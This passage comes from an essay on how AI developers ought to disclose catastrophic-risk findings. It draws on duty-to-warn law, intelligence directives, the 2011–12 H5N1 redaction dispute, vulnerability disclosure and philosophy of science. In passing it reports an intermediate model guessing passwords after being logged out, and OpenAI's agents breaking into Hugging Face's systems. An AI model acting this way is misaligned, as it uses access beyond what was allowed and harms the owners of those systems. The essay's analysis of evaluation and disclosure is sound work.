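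The overall rating is nearly irrelevant to customers. In the August report, Anthropic argued that known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use of its models than through internal use. A customer who switched from Opus 5.5 back to Opus 5 would therefore hardly change her own exposure. She could refuse to buy from Anthropic, but that would put pressure on the company without protecting her.

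Customers can learn more from small, specific findings. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that an intermediate version of the model tried to guess common passwords after a service it was using accidentally logged it out. Anthropic did not regard occasional acts of this kind as a significant catastrophic risk. But a small firm deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised in its accounts would probably learn more from this incident than from being told that the risk is "very low".

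Decisions about work require more information. An engineer considering a job at an AI company is deciding whether to contribute to a risk that falls on other people, and she may reasonably want to judge the company's argument for herself before she joins. Even a precise conclusion is a poor basis for her decision. But few people are in her position, so the company could show them more in confidence than it publishes.

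In politics, a rating can help a person decide whether AI risk deserves her time, donation or vote. It helps less in deciding what to ask for, and citizens who try to decide that together need more information than each would need alone.

### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason to think that individuals, too, need more than results. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she argues that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions that make decisions about them, including decisions made with algorithms. She bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is roughly the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. An explanation can help someone work out how to get a better outcome in the future, and notice and contest a mistake or an unfair rule in a past decision.

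People need more than a result to decide what to do. A loan applicant who hears only "no," for example, can't tell whether to pay off a credit card, correct an error in her file or complain about discrimination. She needs to know something about the basis of the decision, even if she never sees the bank's software.

Vredenburgh was writing about decisions that single out individuals. Releasing an AI model doesn't do that, but it exposes people to a risk they can't opt out of, which gives them at least as much reason to want to speak up. Someone who reads the hypothetical developer's statement, "threshold not crossed, risk low", can say she is worried, but she can't object that 10% is too high for a weapons test, because the developer withheld the figure.

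A defender of redacted disclosure can answer that this complaint belongs under other moral grounds. Challenging a developer's threshold and demanding a justification is a matter of accountability, and pressing for a law that sets a lower threshold is a matter of democratic participation. The autonomy ground covers what a person does with her own life, and for that she needs to know the size of the risk, not the reasoning behind it.

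This answer works for the part of self-advocacy that concerns the past, because correcting an institution's errors is already a matter of accountability, and it would be odd to count the same failure twice. It works less well for the part that concerns the future. Like the loan applicant, someone exposed to a catastrophic risk wants to know which of her own actions would make a difference. She needs to know where the risk comes from, whether she can affect it, and what would cause the developer to revise its view. These are reasons, though modest ones, and a developer can give them without describing any tests.

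The answer also has the drawback of making the autonomy ground fairly undemanding. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse and complaining about it. People can't leave a global risk, so most of what remains to them is complaint. If complaint falls under accountability and democracy, the autonomy ground becomes easy for a developer to satisfy, largely because it no longer covers people's most important decisions.

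### When a conclusion is enough

A conclusion without methods can meet that smaller demand. It has to state the risk itself, not only whether the risk is acceptable, and do so precisely enough for readers to apply their own tolerance. A doctor can find out what a particular patient cares about, as the court in *Montgomery* required, but a published report goes to everyone and has to allow for readers who are more cautious than its writers. The report also has to specify the harm, the people exposed, the period, and what readers can do about it, even if the answer is "nothing". If the level of risk has changed since the last report, the developer should explain why.

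A developer could meet these conditions in a paragraph. To use invented numbers, it might estimate a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that its models will contribute to a specified kind of catastrophe in the next year. It could add that the upper figure has doubled since the previous report because it hasn't finished investigating certain incidents, and that it expects to revise the estimate by a given date. It could also explain that the risk comes mostly from its own use of the models, so customers can't reduce it by switching to an older one. Someone saving for retirement could use this statement if she had reason to believe it, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

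Some people would still need more, as the worker's doctor does after an accident. One is the engineer with the job offer. Another is a contractor whom a developer asks to test a model on dangerous biological material, and who has to decide whether the precautions would protect her well enough. Both choices depend on how the developer reached its conclusion, so a summary for the general public, however precise, doesn't satisfy the autonomy ground for these people.

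## What warning and rescue require

Someone who knows of a grave danger can warn the people it threatens and equip those whose job is to protect them. A man who sees smoke in a block of flats should shout "fire" to the residents. When the fire brigade arrives, he should tell them which floor the fire is on and that there are gas cylinders in the basement. The firefighters need those details, even though the residents can act without them. The rescue ground covers both duties, so a redacted disclosure that is good enough to warn the people at risk may be no use to those who have to protect them.

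### Warning the victim

The best-known American case on the duty to warn began with a murder. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but it was easy to tell that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The director of psychiatry ordered no further action to confine him, nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and on October 27 Poddar killed her. (This is her parents' account. The courts had to decide whether they could sue if it was true.)

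In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of the patient who killed her. A therapist who determines that a patient is a serious danger to someone, or should have done so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, or notifying the police. The therapists had notified the police, but the court still allowed the parents to argue that they had breached their duty by failing to warn Tarasoff. Justice Mosk agreed with the result but doubted that the law should require more than the report to the police.

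The court said that a therapist should reveal a confidence only when this is necessary to avert danger, and should then protect the patient's privacy as far as preventing the harm allows. Tarasoff needed to know who wanted to kill her and that he seemed to mean it. The notes from his therapy sessions would have added little to her safety. A conclusion without most of its evidence can therefore be the right warning for a potential victim.

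Professional societies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. By the same reasoning, a developer that suspects a grave danger can't stay silent merely because its tests are unreliable.

A developer is also more closely connected to the danger than the therapists were. The common law generally doesn't require people to warn strangers about what someone else may do, but the court made an exception because of the therapist's relationship with the patient. A developer built the system it is worried about and sells access to it. That seems to give the developer at least as strong a moral duty to warn, though a court might not extend the law that far.

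### Warning while protecting the source

US intelligence agencies have a written procedure for giving people a conclusion while hiding how they reached it. ODNI's *Duty to Warn* is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. James Clapper, then the director, signed it on July 21, 2015, as Intelligence Community Directive 191. It applies when an agency obtains "credible and specific" information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must then warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting the victim, who need not be American. The procedure works roughly as follows:

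1. An employee who finds such information reports it to the agency immediately.
2. A senior officer reviews whether it is credible and specific enough to permit a meaningful warning.
3. A different senior officer decides whether to waive the duty. The agency may waive it if, for example, the victim already knows, the victim is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or a warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources, methods or operations.
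4. If the duty stands, the agency writes an unclassified "tearline" where possible. This is a passage that it can detach from a secret report and pass on, and it must leave out anything that identifies sources and methods.
5. The agency delivers the warning in person or by other verifiable means, or anonymously if nothing else would protect its sources. It keeps records of each warning and of each decision not to warn.

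If an agency is unsure whether a threat meets the standard, and has no reason for a waiver, it should inform the victim.

A warning of this kind can include very little information. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) recounts a story from Rick Francona, a former intelligence officer. In 1995 he was with a CIA team in northern Iraq that had to tell an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had marked him for death. The team falsely said they were from the State Department and gave him no evidence, but he learned what he needed to know in order to leave.

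The agencies seem to have taken on this duty voluntarily. FAS found no statute or precedent that required it, and the directive gives victims no right to enforce it. Congress has since added to this duty for threats inside the United States. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, an agency that warns a US person there must also tell the FBI director and anyone officially protecting that person.

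Developers could easily copy the directive's separation between the officer who judges the threat and the officer who can waive the warning. This would stop one person from deciding that a threat is too vague because a warning would be awkward. The directive's examples of reasons for waiver are also narrower than developers' reasons for redacting, and none of them is commercial.

### Kerman and Crocus City Hall

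The United States warned two adversary governments before the Islamic State carried out a large attack in each of their countries in early 2024.

On January 3, 2024, two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The victims were commemorating Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the US had killed in a drone strike four years earlier. According to Newsday (2024), a US official told reporters that the government had privately warned Iran that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan, was preparing an attack. Accounts of the warning's contents differ. *US reportedly warned Iran ahead of deadly ISIS bombings* (Berman, 2024) quotes an official who described it only as a warning of "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders", which would not have told the police where to go.

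But Iran Times (2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US warning came early enough, and was specific enough about the location, that it might have helped Iran stop the attack. It adds that, according to other news reports, the US had identified the anniversary and the tomb. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) reports that the warning came more than a week before the bombing.

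Iran may have acted on the US warning despite that headline. Iran said the bombers found security at the tomb too tight and blew themselves up well outside the cemetery. Iran Times suggested that the guards might have been there because of the warning, though a commemoration for a famous general would have had guards anyway. Iran's state news agency later reported that unnamed sources denied the *Journal* story. If the warning did tighten security at the tomb, it probably saved some people there but left others exposed a short distance away.

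The United States privately warned Russia on March 6. US officials told The Washington Post that the warning identified Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, as a potential target, and one of them said it also mentioned Islamic State plans to attack a synagogue. On March 7 the US Embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours. The same day, the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that it had prevented an attack on a Moscow synagogue. The private warning gave no exact date but said an attack could come within days, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall*.

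On March 19 President Vladimir Putin dismissed the Western warnings as "outright blackmail" meant to destabilise Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall and set the building on fire. Russian media reported that specialised police units took more than an hour to arrive.

### Why the warnings did not prevent the attacks

Sergei Naryshkin, Russia's head of foreign intelligence, called the US information "too general" and said it had not let Russia fully identify the attackers. The US ambassador, Lynne Tracy, called it "concrete, timely, and credible". Both governments had reputations to protect, and the claim that the US named the venue comes from anonymous American officials.

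The two accounts may be compatible. A warning can name a building without naming the people who plan to attack it. That is enough for guards to search bags at the door, but detectives need names, phone numbers or addresses to arrest the plotters beforehand. Douglas London, a retired CIA officer, suggested in RFE/RL's *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking* that Washington might have gone public because it lacked the detail that would have let Russia foil the attack.

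The timing was vague too. The embassy's 48-hour warning period ended on March 9, and the attack came 13 days later. A 15-year-old who worked in the coat check at Crocus said that managers had told staff about a possible attack soon after the public alert, and that the venue had introduced stricter checks with dogs. So someone seems to have acted on a warning at first. Some US officials speculated to the Post that the Russian services relaxed when nothing happened in the next few days.

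There is also good evidence of distrust, at least at the top. The embassy issued its alert about a week before a presidential election in which the Kremlin wanted a high turnout. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russia's security agencies, told RFE/RL that Putin probably took it for an attempt to frighten voters. *Why Russia's Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (Schmitt, Sonne and Schwirtz, 2024) quotes Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a former US intelligence analyst, who thought the FSB and Putin could easily dismiss information that did not fit their belief that the US was out to get Russia. She said only that this "may have" led to the failure.

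Distrust doesn't explain everything, because the FSB apparently acted on the threat to the synagogue, and Putin had thanked the United States for tips that helped prevent attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019. Relations were much worse by 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The war had also absorbed much of the security services' attention, so they might have protected the concert hall badly even if they had fully believed the warning.

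It is hardest to show that missing evidence was the problem. The New York Times reported that American officials shared only the necessary information about the plot because they feared that Russia might discover their sources or methods. An intercepted message might have convinced the FSB, but a reader who thought the warning was a trick could also think the intercept was forged. Neither Naryshkin nor Putin complained that the Americans had failed to prove their case.

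Missing detail more plausibly mattered in an earlier tip that went the other way. In 2011 the FSB told the FBI and CIA that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a Chechen-born man living in the United States, had turned to radical Islamism and might join a militant group in Russia. The FBI spent three months checking his background and found no links to terrorism. The Americans asked the FSB for more information and got no reply. In 2013 Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. The Justice Department's inspector general also found flaws in how US agencies had handled the tip, and nobody has shown that the FSB had information that would have prevented the bombing. Still, the Americans took a bare conclusion seriously, investigated it, and got stuck when they needed the evidence behind it.

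These cases suggest that people can take precautions without seeing sources or methods if the warning tells them where to look, for how long, and what kind of attack to expect. It also helps if they can ask questions afterwards and are told when the danger has passed or has lasted longer than expected. None of the cases clearly shows what difference evidence would have made.

A developer's rating of "low" would fail the directive's requirement that information be specific. Redaction is only part of the reason, since the developer usually doesn't know where or when a catastrophe would happen. The duty to warn individuals is stronger when the developer knows who the victim is. If its agents have broken into a company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer should tell that company at once. When a danger threatens everyone, rescue depends mostly on institutions that can reduce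 it for the whole population.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists had information that such institutions wanted. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in influenza research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

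The conclusion alone, that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, was important to anyone planning for a pandemic because scientists had not previously known whether this was possible. The details, including the specific mutations, could help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but they could also help someone make a dangerous virus.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, what the journals should print, and the board unanimously recommended redaction. On December 20, 2011, the National Institutes of Health announced in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* that the government had asked the authors and editors to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would allow replication. The request was not binding. The government also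 promised to work on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

Members of the board defended this in a January 2012 article, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They argued that knowing such a virus was possible would let the world start preparing, while the methods would mainly add to the danger. In their view, publishing only the basic result would therefore bring most of the benefit with the least risk.

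That argument overlooks the difference between what the public needs and what its protectors need. The journals' editors took that difference into account when they agreed to consider redacted versions only if the government found a way to get the full details to the influenza researchers and surveillance laboratories that could use them.

#### The Geneva meeting

On February 16 and 17, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the two lead researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of the two papers. They agreed that redacting these papers was "not viable".

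According to the WHO's report, the participants thought the data on mutations would help laboratories detect potentially pandemic strains early, and might help with vaccines. Redaction would delay this work, because no system existed for giving the details only to those who needed them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, run the system, and keep the material confidential among scattered groups in many countries with different laws. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions US and Dutch export rules on sensitive information as one obstacle. Some participants also doubted that redaction would keep much secret, since the researchers had used no new methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

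Participants in the meeting wanted the journals to wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the work to the public before publishing.

The group was not neutral. Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, describes it as mainly flu researchers, who would naturally value open exchange in their own field. He also reports that Paul Keim, who chaired NSABB and attended the meeting, still disagreed with full publication, as did the US government's representatives. But Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert, argued for publishing on practical grounds, because many flu researchers had already seen the papers and restricting them would achieve little.

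The difficulty of keeping details among many recipients is partly arithmetic. Suppose each laboratory that receives them has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. If there are *n* laboratories, the chance of at least one leak is:

*1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ*

The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 10 laboratories and about 63% with 200. These numbers are invented, and a leak to one curious colleague is much less serious than a leak to the public. But a list that includes every laboratory watching for bird flu may not stay secret for long, while a short list would leave out some of the places where the virus is most likely to appear.

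#### The board changes its mind

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It now had new findings on how the virus was evolving in nature, a classified security briefing, and clarifications from the authors, including that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air. The board also learned that the government still had no mechanism for controlled access, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012).

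In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority gave these main reasons:

- The data did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets.
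- Knowing specific mutations might improve surveillance in birds, humans and other mammals, and help officials judge which strains were dangerous, how large a vaccine stockpile to keep and which strains to put in vaccines.
- Preparing for pandemics depends on countries sharing information freely. If the United States appeared to be holding back useful health data, others might cooperate less.
- Both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

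The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that the altered viruses were both transmissible and as dangerous as the original strain, so his paper could help someone misuse the research soon. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, which involved less virulent strains.

The dissenters also doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance much. Wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and laboratories that focused on the published mutations could miss more important ones. The existing surveillance system was also poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They accepted that the data might eventually be useful but did not expect the full benefits soon.

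This objection is strong because a rescuer who can't yet use a detail has a weaker claim to receive it, and no claim to have it published. The majority was also tentative, listing "potential" benefits that it said more research would have to validate. But laboratories could hardly learn to use the mutation data without having it.

One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, charged in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse its position. He also wrote that Fouchier had told the board about a further finding not in the manuscript, so the vote had only postponed the problem until the next paper. The board recommended that Fouchier leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a highly lethal virus that could spread through the air.

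*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The rescuers in this case needed the details, and publication was the only way to reach all of them quickly. That supports a narrower lesson than the warning against redaction sometimes drawn from the case. The board changed its position partly because the information looked less dangerous than it had in December, and it still wanted to keep the most dangerous details out of print. The majority did not argue that surveillance requires the public to see mutations. All the board's members, including the six dissenters, wanted the government to create a secure way to share such findings with those who had a legitimate need.

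### How software maintainers get the details first

The software industry practices a version of what the board wanted, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or group that can repair it. The report has to be technical, often with a demonstration of the attack, because a maintainer told only that "the browser is unsafe" wouldn't know what to fix. After the maintainer releases a repair, the researcher publishes the details.

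A private warning about a software flaw usually comes with a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for serious flaws, normally gives maintainers 90 days to release a repair. If they release one in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes the details when the deadline passes. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry and keeps the flaw from staying secret indefinitely.

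In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also tells the public, within a week of reporting a flaw, which maintainer and product are involved and when the deadline expires. This redacted disclosure omits technical details at first, but the people who can act on the flaw get full details, and everyone else should see more by the deadline. OpenAI likewise privately reported the two flaws that Astra found in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

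Publishing the details later also helps with rescue. Users learn why the update is urgent, other programmers can look for the same mistake in their own code, and researchers can check whether the repair works. By then the details are less dangerous, but they can still do harm because some users will not have updated.

The method works well for software because one maintainer can usually write a repair and send it to millions of machines. By contrast, a vaccine may take months or years to develop, and governments then have to persuade people to take it. The board made a related suggestion in its November 2012 report, that it might be appropriate to delay communicating a finding until countermeasures exist and are widely available. But if the delay also kept the finding from vaccine scientists, it could prevent them from developing those countermeasures.

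Dangers from AI fall between these cases. If the developer still controls the dangerous model, the developer is the maintainer and can add a safeguard or withdraw the model without telling anyone how the attack works. If anyone can download the model, or another company's model has the same ability, the developer can't fix the problem alone.

### Which protectors need the details

The useful distinction is between protectors who respond to a danger in general and those who must block a particular route to it.

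| Protector | What it can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff at a venue | Search visitors and post guards | The place, the period and the kind of attack |
| Health ministry | Buy vaccines and protective equipment, prepare hospitals | The kind of disease, how likely it is and how soon |
| Bird flu laboratory | Spot dangerous changes in samples | The specific mutations |
| Software maintainer | Repair the program | The flaw and how an attack uses it |
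| Company that makes DNA to order | Refuse dangerous orders | Which orders would get past its checks |
| Another AI developer | Look for the same ability in its own model | How the test worked and what the model did |

The security staff and the ministry can act on a conclusion alone if it is much more specific than a risk rating of "low". A ministry told that AI systems may soon help people spread a respiratory virus can buy masks without knowing how the systems would help. It would want to trust the source before spending a lot of money, but an official could read the evidence in confidence, or the ministry could start with a cheap precaution.

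The others in the table need more than a conclusion to do their jobs. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can explain how to get an order for dangerous DNA past a manufacturer's checks. Manufacturers wouldn't learn what to change from a public announcement that "biological risk has increased." They would learn it if the developer published the method, but criminals could probably use the method before the manufacturers fixed their checks. The developer should instead give the manufacturers the method privately and ask when they expect to have the checks fixed.

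Sometimes the details have to be public. If the protectors are too numerous or too scattered to list, as the surveillance laboratories arguably were in 2012, publication may be the only way to reach them in time. Publication is also easier to justify when capable attackers could work out the details anyway. If every user has to act, for example by installing an update, they all need to know at least that the update exists.

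Developers can share privately only with protectors they know about and trust. An American company's list will probably include American agencies, large manufacturers and a few research groups. It may well leave out a health ministry in a poorer country or a small firm with a vulnerable product, although the people they protect are just as exposed. The WHO participants worried about access for countries where H5N1 was circulating, and that worry helped defeat redaction in 2012. An international body could pass details on to protectors a developer wouldn't think of, but a longer list would create more chances of a leak.

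The duty to equip protectors therefore rarely depends on how much of a risk report the developer publishes. A developer can publish a heavily redacted report and still meet the duty if it has already given the missing parts to the right laboratories, manufacturers and agencies. But if it withholds even one passage that a manufacturer needs, it can violate the duty despite publishing nearly everything else. Outsiders can't tell whether protectors have received what they need unless the developer tells them. It could follow Project Zero's example and publish what kinds of protectors it has informed, when it informed them, and when it expects to release more.

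## What citizens and legislators need in order to judge AI risk

Protectors who have the details can reduce a danger, but on the democratic ground, citizens and the legislators they elect should decide how much of it to accept. These decisions may include whether a company can release a model at all and which tests it must pass first. How much of a developer's method citizens and legislators need to see depends on how much of it involves deciding what risk is acceptable.

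### The publicity requirement

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person taking it could not make its underlying principle public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity notes that this test can only identify wrongs, and that it applies to the principle, not the action, so it may leave room for actual secrecy. For example, a developer could openly announce that it withholds whatever would help someone build a weapon, but it could hardly announce that it withholds whatever would delay a launch.

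John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society's basic principles of justice must be public, meaning that citizens know what the principles are and know that others accept them too. This publicity condition applies to a society's most general rules, so it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a sample size.

The philosopher Seth Lazar applies a publicity requirement to computer systems and the organisations that run them. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. People who govern have to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and their right to have it. Good results justify only what the power is used for. The publicity requirement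 is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

Lazar illustrates this with a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by cannot establish that the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any.

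Lazar's argument seems to cover the invented developer's choice of a 10% threshold, even if it doesn't cover every decision about a product. Lazar writes mostly about systems that make decisions about people, such as welfare algorithms and content moderation, and a developer that releases a model doesn't obviously govern anyone. But this developer set a norm for how good a model may become at weapons work before the company has to treat it as dangerous, and the people exposed to the danger had no say.

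Lazar considers the objection that patients sensibly take medicines that work for reasons nobody understands. He replies that this is tolerable because trials can measure whether a treatment works, and because patients usually have reason to trust doctors, whose interests match theirs. Neither condition holds for a developer's claim that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Lazar doesn't require a technical account of how a model works, and he accepts that explanations sometimes shouldn't be public. An army that uses AI against an enemy, for example, should explain its decisions in a secure setting to the representatives who oversee it, not to the enemy. A developer could therefore satisfy much of his requirement by showing legislators a passage it withholds from the public.

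### Aims for citizens, means for experts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's view of democracy would require much less of developers. He proposes a division of labour in which citizens are "charged with the task of defining the aims the society is to pursue" and legislators, with the help of experts, work out the means (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017, a blog that criticised the proposal). According to the blog, Christiano concedes that voters don't know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one, but thinks the typical citizen is competent to deliberate about aims.

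People already deal with most technical questions this way. A town can vote for a bridge that carries 40-tonne lorries without voting on the grade of steel, and the voters lose no control over their town as a result. They would gain nothing from voting on the steel, because few of them could say which grade was better, and learning would take time from work, family or political questions they do understand.

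This division of labour also protects political equality. If people had to read test designs to have a say over AI, those with technical degrees and free time would have the most influence. Everyone can have a view on how much danger to accept in exchange for better medicines or cheaper software. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, discusses political equality and the division of labour together.

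The view also does not require blind faith in experts. In earlier work, Christiano gave the wider expert community the job of ruling out theories with no serious support, and relied on people with partial expertise, such as political advisers, to notice when specialists were serving their own aims.

On this view, citizens in a democracy might need only the conclusion. The public would decide that no company may release a model that succeeds at a certain weapons test 10% of the time or more. Biologists and engineers would run the test and report a result such as "threshold not crossed", from which citizens would learn whether the company had respected the public's aim. Publishing the test as well would create a danger without giving voters anything they could use.

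Redacted disclosure as now practiced falls short of this arrangement. In the invented case, the company chose the 10% threshold and then withheld it, so citizens can't compare the company's aim with their own. The wider community of experts also can't rule out a bad test without seeing it. A legislature could remedy the first fault by writing the threshold into law, and independent specialists could address the second by examining the test in private. A harder problem is whether experts can apply the public's aim without choosing any aims themselves.

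### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should demand much more certainty when it tests whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than when it tests a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wanted to know what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought it high enough.

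Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. A simple calculation shows how values enter. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one, and let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it does less expected harm than holding it back only if

*p × H < (1 − p) × D*, which is the same as *p < D ÷ (D + H)*

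Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as delaying a safe one should release the model if the chance that it is dangerous is below 10%. If they think it is 999 times as bad, the chance has to be below 0.1%. Two people can agree about every measurement and still disagree about the release, because no experiment can determine how many months of delay are worth accepting to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic.

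Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin argued that scientists can avoid the problem because they shouldn't be expected to weigh the consequences of error. In the version of this objection that Rudner considered, scientists should report the strength of the evidence and let others decide whether it is enough. Rudner answered that scientists then have to accept the hypothesis that the evidence has that strength, which is again a value judgment. This reply is rather weak, since whether a probability is 5% or 6% usually matters much less than whether to release a model. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion on other grounds, including limits on how scientists can present results to policymakers.

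Neither side of the dispute supports redacted disclosure, in which a developer publishes only its conclusion. On Rudner's view, that conclusion contains a value judgment that the public should be able to see. His critics hold that scientists should report the strength of the evidence and leave the decision to others, which a developer fails to do when it publishes its decision without the evidence.

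### One test result, two conclusions

The hypothetical developer's model succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts. Suppose a legislature has set the danger threshold at a 10% success rate but has not specified how to compare test results with it. The developer could use either of two reasonable rules.

Under one rule, the developer compares the observed rate, 5%, with the threshold and reports "not crossed". Under the other, the developer also considers that the model's true success rate may be higher than 5%, because 60 attempts are a small sample. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, is about 14%. (If the true rate were 14%, the model would succeed 3 times or fewer in only about 2.5% of such tests.) Because 14% is above the threshold, the developer reports "cannot rule out".

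| Successes in 60 attempts | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Report under the observed-rate rule | Report under the upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 1 | 1.7% | 9% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | Not crossed | Cannot rule out |
| 5 | 8.3% | 18% | Not crossed | Cannot rule out |
| 6 | 10% | 21% | Crossed | Cannot rule out |

A developer that uses the observed rate can report "not crossed" after as many as 5 successes, while one that uses the upper bound can do so only after 0 or 1. Neither has made a mathematical error. Using the observed rate makes a developer more likely to clear a dangerous model. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would succeed 3 times or fewer in about one test in seven. A developer that uses the upper bound is more likely to hold back a safe model, which hurts the company and customers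 who could have used it.

A developer that publishes only "threshold not crossed, risk low" doesn't tell readers whether it preferred to risk overestimating the danger or underestimating it. OpenAI at least made its uncertainty plain in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical.

More testing would reduce the conflict. With 8 successes in 160 attempts, the observed rate is still 5%, but the upper bound falls below 10%, and both rules give "not crossed". But testing takes time and money, and somebody has to decide when to stop.

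A legislature that sets a risk threshold without a decision rule leaves part of its decision to the developer, perhaps without noticing. It could fix this by requiring companies to compare the upper bound of their risk estimate with the threshold, which would not help an attacker.

### Would the decision rule be enough?

Publishing the rule would be an improvement. Lazar describes Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of people debt notices for welfare payments it had wrongly classed as overpaid. A class action revealed that the system had applied an income-averaging rule, which Lazar thinks it should not have used. Once people knew the rule, they could object to it without seeing the software.

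But a decision rule starts from a count, and people also make choices when they count. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended Rudner's argument from the final acceptance of a hypothesis to earlier stages of research. Her main example is a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Regulators relied on this study to set limits for dioxins, a class of industrial pollutants. The researchers fed dioxin to female rats for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours.

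Pathologists examined those slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours in the same pieces of liver. The seven members of the 1990 panel had a newer classification system that was supposed to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the difficult slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their review.

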